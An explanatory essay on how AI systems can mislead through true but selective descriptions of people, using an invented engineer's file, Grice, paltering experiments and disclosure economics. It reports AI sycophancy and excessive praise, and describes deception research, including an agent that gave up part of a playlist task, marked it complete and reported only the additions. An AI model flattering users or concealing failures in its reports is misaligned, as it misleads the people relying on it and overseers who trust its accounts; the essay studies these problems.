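# Accurate but flattering: how AI systems describe the people they serve

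## What is an accurate but flattering portrait, and where do AI systems write them?

An accurate but flattering portrait is a description of a person's abilities, record, work or character that contains only true statements but leaves the reader with too high an opinion of that person. The writer creates this impression by choosing what to include, stress and leave out. Referees and fond relatives have long written this way. AI systems built on language models now describe people too, in texts ranging from a chatbot's summary of its user to the first draft of an employee's annual review. Researchers have studied few of these descriptions directly. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as summaries of products and policies, news previews and ordinary conversation, and applies only partly to portraits of people.

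An invented example shows the mechanism. Mara Lind, who does not exist, is an engineer at a firm that services industrial pumps and boilers. Her employee file holds 20 documented facts. Fourteen are favourable:

1. Holds a professional engineering licence.
2. Finished 16 of 20 projects on schedule last year.
3. Has the shortest average repair time in her team of four.
4. Trained three junior engineers, all of whom passed their certification exam.
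5. Brought her largest project in 6% under budget.
6. Redesigned a pump control, which cut one client's energy use by 11%.
7. Wrote the maintenance manual that her team uses.
8. Spotted an invoicing error worth $14,000.
9. Received written thanks from two clients.
10. Took on-call duty over two holiday periods.
11. Had no unplanned absence in three years.
12. Completed a course in vibration analysis.
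13. Gave a talk at the firm's technical day.
14. Scored 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness in a survey of colleagues.

Six are unfavourable:

15. Received a formal warning for restarting a boiler without the required safety check.
16. Ranks 29th among the firm's 40 engineers for average repair time.
17. Filed inspection reports late in five of the past twelve months.
18. Had one client ask for a different engineer.
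19. Overspent on two smaller projects.
20. Made a calculation error that a reviewer caught before installation.

Here is a portrait that uses four of them:

> Mara Lind is a licensed professional engineer who finished 16 of her 20 projects on schedule last year. She has the shortest average repair time on her team, and all three of the junior engineers she trained passed their certification exam.

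Nothing in it is false, but a plant manager hiring someone to run a boiler room would want to know about the skipped check, and would probably feel cheated on learning of it later. For that manager, the warning is a material fact, meaning one that would change the judgement or decision at hand. The late inspection reports are probably material too, but the talk at the technical day is immaterial for almost any job. Materiality depends on the decision, so the same two sentences could be fair in the programme of an engineers' dinner and misleading in a job reference.

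"Too high an opinion" also needs a benchmark, and the natural one is the opinion a sensible reader would form from the whole file. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, defines misleadingness similarly, as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true.

### Four tools of flattery without falsehood

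A writer can flatter Lind truthfully through omission, the order and space given to facts, word choice, and the choice of comparison group. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) comes closest to measuring these choices. It tested 12 language model configurations on 160 invented scenarios, each with six facts about something like a financial product. Three facts were favourable and three adverse, and all were stipulated to be true. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as higher uptake. The difference between the two summaries is the distortion. The scenarios concern decisions rather than portraits of people, but the scores are easy to apply to a portrait of Lind.

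Omission is the most obvious way to flatter accurately, and no short portrait can avoid it. A writer who drew four of the 20 facts at random would get an all-favourable set about one time in five (1,001 of the 4,845 possible sets), so a single glowing paragraph proves little about how its writer chose. A pattern across many portraits would prove more, as would the absence of a fact that no fair writer would drop. Giannouris and colleagues score selection by taking the share of favourable facts that a summary includes and subtracting the share of adverse ones. The short portrait of Lind scores 4/14 − 0/6, or about 0.29, while an even-handed selection would score near zero. In the related task of writing news previews, *What's Left Unsaid* (2026) identifies omission as by far the most common way factual text misleads, and reports that adding the missing background or condition often fixes it.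 For Lind, one clause about the boiler would correct most of the false impression.

A portrait that includes the unfavourable facts can still flatter through the order of the facts and the space each gets. A longer portrait could spend a page on Lind's achievements and mention the warning in half a sentence, between the vibration course and the technical-day talk. Giannouris and colleagues measure which facts come first and how much of the text goes to each side. Because Lind's file is mostly favourable, a fair portrait need not give the two sides equal space. If each of the 20 facts got the same space, 70% of the portrait would cover her strengths.

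Word choice can make the same fact sound better or worse. "Finished 16 of 20 projects on schedule" and "delivered four of 20 projects late" describe the same year. *A good tennis player does not lose matches*, a paper on how people process such wordings, cites experiments in which readers rated tennis players higher when they saw the share of matches won instead of the share lost, with similar results for basketball players and a project team. *Framing Bias in the Interpretation of Quality Improvement Data* reports a large effect on ratings of organisations. Public health professionals who saw that 95% of people were satisfied with an organisation's work rated its performance at roughly 90%, while those who saw that 5% were dissatisfied rated it at roughly 66%. Wording can also soften a fact without changing any numbers, as when "a formal warning for restarting a boiler without the required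 safety check" becomes "a procedural matter".

The comparison group is the tool that a reader is least likely to notice, because the sentence looks complete. Ranked by the same repair times, Lind is the fastest of four in her team but 29th of 40 in the firm, because her team is slow. A reader could ask how strong the competition was, but *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) gives reason to doubt that many do. In archival data and in experiments with experienced professionals, candidates from schools with generous grading and from forgiving business environments were more likely to win admission or promotion than equally skilled peers. The decision-makers took high nominal performance as a sign of high ability and did not adjust for how easy it was to achieve. This evidence concerns judgements of people, but not text written by AI. *JANUS* does not score comparison groups.

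The models in *JANUS* omitted surprisingly little. Even with an institutional goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones. But they moved favourable facts ahead of adverse ones in about 11 more of every 100 pairs, and all 12 configurations shifted their language in the direction of the goal. The low rate of omission may not carry over to portraits. Six short facts fit easily into a summary, but a system that has to cut twenty facts to four to fit them into two sentences must choose which to keep.

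### Invented and inflated facts are a different problem

The portrait would have contained an invented fact if it had credited Lind with leading the firm's safety programme. "She always delivers on schedule" would have exaggerated her record, since she was late four times. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, similarly separates fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", its term for true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature (what a statement conveys beyond its literal content). Psychologists use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements.

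AI-written descriptions of people are sometimes inflated. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) evaluated personal profiles that an AI system inferred from people's data. The system overrated preciseness by 1.69 points on average. The average size of its errors was also 1.69, so practically all of them were overestimates. Such ratings are wrong, and a developer who finds the bias can correct for it by scaling them down. The short portrait of Lind cannot be corrected this way, because none of its statements is wrong.

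The border is less clear for evaluative words. The phrase "a dependable engineer" does not appear in the file, and whether 16 projects out of 20 support it is a matter of judgement. A careful checker would at least question the phrase, but would pass all four facts in Lind's portrait, so safeguards against invention do not address selection. Lattice, a company that sells human-resources software, promises in *Introducing Evidence-based Review Drafts* that its drafts of performance reviews cite their sources and that the system "won't invent performance that didn't happen". A draft could meet that standard while citing four real compliments and no warning. Duke University's *Streamlining the Performance Review Using Copilot as Your Executive Assistant* (2026), an employee's account of preparing a review with Microsoft's AI assistant, recommends using the tool to gather material from old emails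 and having the human edit for tone and accuracy. That is sensible advice, but the tool selects material as it gathers it, and editing for accuracy will not restore an email it left out.

### Subject, reader and person served

Every portrait involves three roles: the subject, whom it describes; the reader, who forms a belief or makes a decision from it; and the person served, on whose behalf the AI system writes it. When Lind asks a chatbot what it knows about her, she fills all three roles. When she asks it for a CV, she is the subject and the person served, and an employer is the reader. When her manager asks for a draft of her annual review, the system serves the manager.

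Portraits differ mainly in whether the subject or someone else reads them. Lind knows about the boiler, so leaving it out cannot hide it from her, but a flattering portrait can change how much weight she gives it. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in a review of research on flattery that people readily accept praise that fits a favourable view of themselves. Flattery from a computer improves people's mood and their evaluations even when they recognise it as insincere. An employer, by contrast, does not have the file, cannot tell what the portrait leaves out, and depends on Lind to disclose it, which she has good reason not to do.

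AI products write these portraits both for the people described and for other readers. ChatGPT, which reached 1.2 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), offers users a memory summary, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as a high-level view that may omit details. It has also offered a yearly recap, described in OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, and TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026) explains how users can prompt it for their own. Products that write for other readers include review drafting tools like Lattice's and profile tools like the one covered in SHRM's *LinkedIn Tests AI to Write Job Ads Help Profiles* (2023), which picks the most important skills and experiences from a user's page to highlight. That selection is the tool's whole purpose, and few people would object to it in a profile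 that everyone knows is self-promotion.

### Language models, preference training and sycophancy

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They then train it on curated pairs of requests and good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Preference training usually follows. People, or models that imitate their ratings, compare answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes all three stages.

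People like being flattered, so this last stage, preference training, is an obvious possible cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user beyond what the facts support. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 that was "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. But preference training may not be the main cause. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented models and found that the scores before preference training were already at least 92% of the scores after it.

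### What sycophancy research leaves out

Tests for sycophancy mostly miss flattering portraits because they need a user who has put forward a view, a problem or some resistance. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review, identifies five main approaches to measuring sycophancy and no shared definition of it. In one approach, the user asks "Are you sure?" and the test checks whether the model abandons its answer. In another, the user states an identity and the test checks whether the answer changes to suit it. *FIGS* (2026) compares several benchmarks, including SYCON Bench, which tracks whether a model holds its position through five rounds of scripted pushback, and ELEPHANT, which looks for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in a single reply. Lind asks for a two-sentence biography without offering a view, a problem or any resistance, so the model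 has no position to give up.

Praise is more relevant to portraits, but earlier work seldom measured it, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise*. Their method estimates how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and counts only the excess. Saying "great job" for a correct sum is fine with a five-year-old but excessive with an engineer. By this measure, between 12.0% of replies (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 32.3% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) contained excessive praise. The rates depended heavily on the subject, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry. Describing a person is more like moral reasoning than chemistry because there is no answer key, so the result is at least a reason to look for excessive praise in portraits. But the method counts evaluative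 sentences that the model addresses to its user. The portrait of Lind contains almost none, so it would probably score close to zero. A chatty reply that opened by complimenting her question would score higher, though it would not mislead an employer.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count the omission of relevant concerns as a form of sycophancy, but they test whether a model fails to challenge a claim the user has made. The older literature on flattery between humans fits portraits better. In Du and colleagues' summary of it, flattery can combine accurate information with a biased evaluation, and leaving out faults is an ordinary way to flatter.

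The audience also differs. Du and colleagues observe that a sycophantic reply usually reaches only the user, whereas a reference influences a third person whom the user may never meet. The user also need not be the person described. A model that leans towards its user's opinion would flatter Lind when she asks for the portrait, but for a manager who dislikes her, it could write an equally accurate one that opens with the boiler.

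## When does a selection of true statements become deception?

Leaving out the most important fact does not always deceive. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice imagines a teacher recommending a pupil for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. Because the teacher writes nothing about philosophy, an experienced reader will infer that the pupil is bad at it.

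Grice explains how the reader infers the teacher's low opinion of the pupil. The teacher wrote the letter, so he is not refusing to cooperate. He taught the pupil, so he does not lack information. He also knows that the department wants more information than he gave. He must therefore want to convey something he is reluctant to put on paper, and that makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

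This reasoning depends on what Grice calls the cooperative principle. People normally assume that a speaker is contributing what the purpose of the exchange requires. The principle's maxims include not saying what one believes to be false, being relevant, and being as informative as the purpose requires. When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an unstated meaning that would make it cooperative.

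The teacher's letter is honest because nobody could miss the gap in it. Grice calls such an open violation flouting a maxim, and contrasts it with breaking a maxim quietly, which is liable to mislead. The four-fact portrait of Mara Lind would mislead a plant manager in the second way. It covers her licence, punctuality, repair speed and training of juniors, which he wants to know about, so he has no reason to look for a hidden message. He will probably assume that a writer who knew of a serious safety lapse would have mentioned it. The philosophy department relies on the same assumption when it works out what the teacher's letter means.

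Inferring a referee's opinion from what a letter omits becomes unreliable when an AI system writes the letter, because the inference assumes that the writer knows the subject and chose to stay silent. A language model may have left out philosophy because nobody gave it the pupil's marks, or because it had to keep the letter to two sentences. Applying Grice's reasoning could then lead a reader to reject a good philosopher, but abandoning it would mean missing the hint when a human referee intended one.

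### Is misleading someone better than lying to them?

Many people, including many philosophers, have thought that misleading someone with true statements is less wrong than lying. A liar says something he believes to be false, while someone who misleads with the truth leaves the listener to draw the false conclusion. In 1997 the philosopher Jonathan Adler set out one defence of this view, which is that listeners are responsible for the inferences they draw, so a person who draws a false one shares responsibility for it in a way that the victim of a lie does not. Another defence is that lies do more basic damage, because as long as people avoid outright falsehood, others can at least rely on the literal content of what they hear.

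Jennifer Saul doubts that there is any general moral difference between lying and misleading. Her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) describes a man who wants to kill his guest and cooks with peanut oil, knowing that she has a dangerous peanut allergy. When the guest asks about peanuts, he truthfully replies that he put none in the food. Saul finds it absurd that he acted even slightly better than if he had lied. She allows for exceptions in special settings such as courtrooms, where an opposing lawyer can probe a witness's exact words. Even if a misled listener was careless, the speaker is no less guilty, just as a thief is no less guilty when a tourist leaves a bag open.

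The arguments for leniency are weaker for portraits than for conversation. Someone who hears an evasive answer can ask a follow-up question, so it is fair to hold them partly responsible for not asking. The plant manager usually has only the text. If it falsely said that Lind holds a licence, he could check a public register, but he has no similar way to discover a warning in another firm's files. He can rely on each of the four facts, but they are not enough for him to judge whether to put her in charge of a boiler.

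This dispute is about how wrong it is to mislead with the truth. Both sides accept that true statements can mislead, so we can't use either position to tell which true descriptions are deceptive.

### How speakers and their targets judge paltering

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on how well paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, works and what people think of it. The experiments concern negotiations between people and include no AI or portraits. The paper uses "lying by omission" narrowly, to mean failing to correct a false belief that someone already holds. By these definitions, the portrait of Lind would be a palter rather than a lie by omission if its writer meant to mislead, because the writer actively offers true statements.

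In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land that was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. A trained assistant played a buyer who planned commercial development. When the student asked about the plan, the assistant told the truth, lied, or paltered, which means misleading someone with a true statement, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Of the students who heard the truth, 92% believed that the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price students would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The palter was almost as effective as the lie, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant.

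People in a position to mislead see a large moral difference between lying and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Some could either admit this or lie about it, and 55% lied. Others could either admit it or palter by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather, and 71% paltered. Paltering was the more common choice even though it offered a 60% chance of a sale, compared with 80% for lying. On a seven-point scale of how ethical the misleading reply was, the palter averaged 4.05 and the lie 2.12.

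People who are paltered to judge it much more harshly than those who do it. In another experiment, 155 participants imagined selling land to a buyer and later discovering what he had known. They rated a palter 4.3 out of 7 for being unethical and a lie 4.6, a difference that was again within chance. Two further experiments compared both sides' views of the same act. When 258 people imagined the car sale, those in the seller's role rated their own palter 3.4 out of 7 for honesty and trustworthiness, and those in the buyer's role rated it 2.5. The gap was wider among 98 pairs who negotiated online. Buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it 2.8. Of the buyers told to be honest, 20% paltered anyway.

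Rogers and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the speaker thinks about whether the words were true, while the target thinks about the false belief. This is a reason not to let the person who benefits from a portrait judge its fairness, though it does not prove the targets right. If Lind checks an AI draft of her own reference, she will find four true statements and may well feel she has done her duty. People might also judge this more harshly in references than in these negotiations, since they expect a seller to look after his own interests, but the experiments did not test that.

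Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the study's co-authors, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' page *Living #49*, where the other four authors account for their data, three say Gino helped collect data only for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth does not know. None of the figures above come from that survey.

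### Four tests for a deceptive selection

A fair writer has to leave things out, because too much detail can obscure what matters or mislead the reader. Grice lists a maxim to be informative enough and another to be no more informative than the purpose requires. He is unsure whether the second needs to be separate, but notes that surplus detail can mislead hearers because they may think there must be some point to it. A referee who listed all 20 facts about Lind would give a busy reader no idea which ones mattered. A referee who described her one calculation error in detail might leave the impression that she often makes them. Four explanations of what makes some selections deceptive seem plausible: the text predictably creates a false belief, it omits a material fact, it lets down a reader who had a right to expect better, or its writer meant to mislead.

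The false-belief test covers every tool of selective emphasis. It applies to the claim that Lind is the fastest on her team, which suggests a speed that her rank of 29th out of 40 does not support. It also applies to true statements that are unfairly harsh. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on at his new job in a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and has not been to prison yet. If the friend is perfectly honest, the reply is true but unfairly suggests that he is not.

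But readers also draw false conclusions from innocent texts. Suppose the programme for an engineers' dinner includes the four-fact portrait, and a guest hires Lind to run a boiler room because of it. The guest now has a false belief about her, and it was predictable that some guest would, but it would be odd to accuse the programme's writer of deception. If we judged deception only by what readers end up believing, we would hold writers responsible for every use anyone makes of their words.

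Asking whether the text omits a material fact is more precise, because it ties the test to a decision and gives a checker something definite to look for. But this test can give the wrong answer in both directions. It would wrongly count the dinner programme as deceptive, because the programme omits a fact that was material to the guest's decision. A reference could also include every material fact and still deceive, for instance by calling the boiler incident "a procedural matter" in the middle of a list of courses. And an omission does no harm if the reader already knows the fact; the plant manager, for example, may have been Lind's supervisor on the day.

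The dinner programme differs from the reference in its purpose. Guests know that a programme is there to introduce people kindly, while an employer asks for a reference to find out about the candidate. People's moral judgements seem to follow such expectations. In a further experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 255 people imagined giving the same misleading answer to someone buying a car. Those asked directly about the engine felt a stronger duty to disclose its problems than those who were not asked (5.4 against 5.0 out of 7), and judged themselves less ethical (2.7 against 3.4). The stronger sense of duty explained part of the difference in ethical ratings. The effect on duty was modest, and even people who had not been asked felt a considerable duty to disclose.

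A writer can also change what the reader expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding that they do not mean to imply it. A portrait headed "Strengths only" does this openly. A notice that a summary may omit details does much less, because it does not tell readers that everything omitted is unfavourable.

This test is weak because someone has to decide what readers have a right to expect. Grice considered basing such expectations on something like a contract between the people talking, but observed that letter writing does not fit that model comfortably. The plant manager and the referee may never have spoken to each other. Customs can help, but they can also be bad. If every referee exaggerates, readers will learn to predict exaggeration and may discount it, but they have not necessarily lost the right to hear about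 a skipped safety check. New kinds of document, such as a chatbot's yearly recap of its user, have hardly any customs to guide readers.

These three tests work better together. A selection is deceptive when it leaves out or obscures a material fact that readers could reasonably expect in this kind of document, and so predictably leaves them with a false belief. By this standard, the reference is deceptive, including the version with the "procedural matter", but the dinner programme is not. Under the law of half-truths, a similar test in some settings is whether a true statement needed a further fact to keep it from misleading. There will be borderline cases, mostly about how much a fact matters and what a reader may expect.

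The remaining factor is intent, which many people would put first and which matters a great deal to blame. A referee who hides the boiler incident to get rid of Lind deserves more blame than one who overlooked the page. But either way, the plant manager ends up with the same false belief and would want it corrected. Intent is also not enough for deception, since a referee who tries to mislead a manager who was there on the day has attempted a deception and failed.

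### Can an AI system deceive without meaning to?

Requiring intent would be especially awkward for AI. Suppose Lind's manager asks for a two-sentence reference and the system picks four compliments. The manager did not ask it to hide anything, its developers never thought about boilers, and nobody knows how to establish whether the model was trying to mislead. If deception requires intent, there may have been no deception. Researchers who study deception by language models have had to take a position on whether intent is necessary, though they have worked with puzzles, factual questions and task reports rather than descriptions of people.

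Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, keep the requirement that deception be deliberate. They adapt a psychological definition of human deception and call a model deceptive if it makes "a deliberate attempt" to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create a belief that the model itself considers false. To look for deliberateness in the models' behavior, they gave 16 models logic puzzles about which people could contact one another. The correct answer was yes for some puzzles and no for others. If a model did much better on one kind than on equally hard puzzles of the other kind, they treated the difference as a sign of a hidden goal. If it got a long puzzle wrong but then correctly answered a simple question about the same facts, they treated this as a sign that it didn't believe its first answer. They consider neither sign conclusive, but take high scores on both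 as strong evidence of deception.

However, a consistent lean doesn't show that a model is trying to deceive. Wu and colleagues also ask every question in reverse, which cancels out a habit of answering yes or no. But a model could still score high on both measures because it lost track of long puzzles and defaulted to assuming that the people were connected, or that they were not. The definition also fits flattering portraits badly, because it requires a belief that the model considers false. A model that picks the most impressive facts about Lind may have formed no view on whether she is safe around boilers.

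In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) call a response deceptive when it systematically misleads in the service of some objective other than giving the user an accurate understanding. This defines deception by behaviour, but their model judge also looks for an attempt to mislead, reading the written reasoning of the model being tested as well as its answer. When the evidence is insufficient, the judge counts the response as not deceptive. The researchers also asked models how likely their own answers were to be factually correct. Low ratings were a good sign of deception, with detection scores of up to 0.99 when the researchers had told the model to give a false answer and up to 0.89 when they had not (0.5 would be chance). This method would probably fail on the portrait of Lind, since a model could correctly give all four of its statements the highest rating.

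*From Hallucination to Scheming* counts outputs as deceptive, regardless of intent, if they systematically create or maintain false beliefs. The cause still matters, because developers might fix a side effect of training by changing the training, but would need to monitor a goal-directed model much more closely. The word "systematically" is useful because a single all-favourable portrait may be due to chance. But like the false-belief test, this definition fails to account for what the reader could reasonably expect.

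In the taxonomy's terms, leaving out the boiler incident is omission, and ranking Lind against a slow team is pragmatic distortion. Few existing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) test for either. Of the 50 that the taxonomy covers, practically all test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion without making it their main subject, one through misdirection in a social deduction game, one through excessive validation of users, and one through unethical persuasion. *JANUS*, which is not among the 50, tests for pragmatic distortion directly, though not in portraits.

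The taxonomy offers a convincing reason for the gap. To test for fabrication, a researcher needs to know what is true. Testing for omission requires deciding what the model should have said, and testing for pragmatic distortion requires judging what readers would infer. Both are harder to settle in advance, and people can reasonably disagree about them. A model could therefore do well on most honesty tests and still write the portrait of Lind.

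### When silence counts as concealment

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for making one of these judgements. It covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using email, shopping and other software, then report back to the user. A model judge compares each report with a record of what the agent saw and did, and can find falsification (an explicit false claim), equivocation (vague or minimising language about a known problem) or concealment.

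Under these rules, an omission counts as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact was material, and the context either implied that the report was complete or created a duty to disclose. In one case, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to update a music playlist. The agent added the songs that the user wanted, but gave up on removing others after seeing a notice that threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the job as complete and reported only the additions. This resembles a flattering description of a person, except that the agent was describing its own work. By contrast, "Eight files were imported; two failed" is an honest report because it discloses that the job is incomplete.

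The rules come close to the combined standard above, since they do not require proof of subjective intention and they include both materiality and what the context leads the reader to expect. They would also treat "a procedural matter" as equivocation. Across the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the judge assigned a type to 414 deceptive reports: 343 falsification, 69 concealment and 2 equivocation. These proportions depend partly on the rules, because the judge checks for falsification first and gives each misleading event only one label.

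To meet the knowledge requirement, the judge must find the point at which the agent received the information, and may not assume the agent knew it merely because it was in a database. This is fair for assessing the agent's conduct, but it leaves a large loophole for portraits. A company could build a reference writer that never opens the disciplinary records. Each reference would pass, and employers would be misled about every candidate with a warning. In that case it makes more sense to judge the whole product, including the choice of files it reads, than to judge the model that wrote the sentences.

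### The same portrait for two jobs

Suppose a manufacturer is considering Lind for a job designing pump controls, in an office where a second engineer checks every calculation. It asks her employer for a reference, and an AI system with access to her whole file sends the four-fact portrait. The boiler incident has little to do with this job. Her average repair time wouldn't matter much either, so the flattering comparison with her team does no harm. Her calculation error is more relevant, but a reviewer caught it, and the manufacturer has reviewers too. The portrait also leaves out the strongest evidence in her favour, the redesigned pump control that cut a client's energy use by 11%. A sensible reader of the full file might well think more highly of her as a designer than a reader of the portrait would. For this job the portrait is fair, though not very informative.

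A second engineer checks Lind's work, so the warning is unlikely to be material. A cautious employer could still reasonably worry that someone who skips one check may skip others. If Lind had to approve her own safety calculations, that worry would be strong enough to make the warning material and change the verdict on the portrait.

Now suppose that a power plant wants to put Lind in charge of boiler safety, and receives the same two sentences in reply to the same request. The reply leaves out her formal warning, which could easily decide the appointment, and her late inspection reports, which also matter. The plant asked her employer because it could not see her record, so it had good reason to expect the reply to mention either one. Her licence and her juniors' exam results will probably make the plant think that she is careful about procedure. The description is deceptive here, whether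 or not anyone meant it to be. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, it is also concealment by the AI system, which had been given the warning. If Lind's manager had given the system only the compliments, the plant would be just as badly misled, but the manager would be responsible.

Lind could use the same two sentences in her own application to the plant, under the heading "Selected achievements". Few employers would expect a safety warning to be mentioned there, so the text would be ordinary self-promotion. But if the application form asked whether she had ever received a safety warning, and her AI assistant filled in the box with those two sentences, the answer would be deceptive even though every statement in it was true.

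## How far can selection shift what a reader believes?

The four-fact portrait of Mara Lind can lead one reader to expect 87% of her file to be favourable and another to expect 60%, even if both reason correctly. The true figure is 70%. The two readers differ only in how they think the writer chose the facts.

Suppose both readers know that the file holds 20 facts, but not how many are favourable. Every count from 0 to 20 seems equally likely to them, so before reading the portrait they expect 10 favourable facts, or 50%. For simplicity, they treat all facts as equally important. They then work out how likely each count was to produce a portrait with exactly four facts, all favourable.

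| Favourable facts in the file | Chance if the writer picks at random | Chance if the writer reports only favourable facts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 100% |
| 10 | 4% | 100% |
| 14 | 21% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The trusting reader takes the four facts for a random sample. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, he weights each possible count of favourable facts by the chance in the middle column. High counts get most of the weight, and the weighted average is 17.3 favourable facts out of 20, or 87%. A shortcut gives the same answer. If a random sample of n facts contains f favourable ones, each unseen fact has a (f + 1)/(n + 2) chance of being favourable, which is 5/6 when all four sampled facts are favourable. The reader therefore expects 13.3 of the 16 unseen facts to be favourable, and adding the four he has seen gives 17.3.

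The sceptical reader knows that the writer reports only favourable facts. Any file with at least four favourable facts would have produced a portrait like this one, so she learns only that the count is at least four. The 17 counts from 4 to 20 are still equally likely, and their average is 12, or 60%.

A reader who is unsure whether the writer is random or selective will arrive at an estimate between those of readers who are sure. Averaged over all the possible files, a random writer produces an all-favourable portrait 20% of the time and a selective writer 81% of the time, so such a portrait is evidence of selection. A reader who began with even odds should now be 80% confident that the writer is selective, and should expect 65% of the file to be favourable.

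Selection therefore does two kinds of harm. The trusting reader overrates Lind by 17 percentage points and thinks there is only a 15% chance that her record is as mixed as it really is, or worse. The sceptical reader doesn't overrate people on average, but she can't tell them apart. She gives the same 60% to an engineer with a spotless file and to one with four compliments and 16 complaints, so the spotless engineer gets no credit for most of the praise she deserves.

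Scepticism can also make readers misjudge an honest description. Suppose a fair writer picks four of the 20 facts about Lind at random and gets three favourable ones and one unfavourable one. A trusting reader would estimate that 68% of the facts are favourable, which is very close to the truth. But a reader used to flattering portraits might assume that writers mention a fault only when they have no favourable facts left. He would conclude that only three of the 20 facts, or 15%, are favourable.

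These percentages don't reflect which facts are material. A plant manager could correctly guess that 70% of the file was favourable and still not know about the skipped safety check.

### When silence gives everything away

In theory, readers can be so sceptical that selection stops working. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he might as well state the number.

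Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. A salesman can always get his product judged at its true worth by disclosing everything, so in equilibrium buyers never judge a product too low. Buyers who understand how salesmen behave are also right on average, so they cannot judge any product too high either.

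If the same reasoning applied to Lind, an employer who saw only four favourable facts would conclude that she had no others, so she would show all 14. The employer would then assume the worst about the remaining six. She would be better off admitting to the late inspection report, the overspent projects and the other lesser faults, since each is less bad than what he might imagine. Eventually only the boiler incident would be left, and she would gain nothing by hiding it.

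This result needs strong assumptions. The seller must know the facts, disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must be able to verify what he tells them. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class rank, which is easy to check, with a claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is not. Buyers must also work out what the seller's silence implies. Milgrom points out that they must, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

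An employer reading a portrait usually cannot do that, since missing records or a two-sentence limit could also explain what it leaves out.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading a short portrait. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the weakest of them. This buyer learns more than the sceptical reader in the calculation because he also considers how impressive the facts are. If one of Lind's four best facts were her talk at the technical day, he would infer that the writer had little else to offer. An outstanding engineer could still stand out with four outstanding facts, but the buyer couldn't tell whether the omitted facts were nearly as good or included a boiler incident.

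### Real readers are not sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the disclosure theory in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Senders therefore seem to have withheld information because they correctly expected to benefit.

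The game did not involve portraits or AI, but employers may well do worse than its receivers. Compliments make omissions in a portrait harder to notice, and employers get poor feedback. They may discover an omission years after hiring someone, if ever, and they never find out how the rejected candidates would have done. Many readers of Lind's portrait would therefore probably expect more than 60% of her file to be favourable, though the experiment does not show how much more.

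### How competition makes praise less informative

Referees and schools usually want their candidates to do well. Economists have modelled what happens when many such evaluators compete, mostly in the case of school grades. An undeserved A is closer to an exaggeration than to a selection of true facts, so these models apply to portraits only by analogy. But they show how praise can become less informative even when readers know it is inflated.

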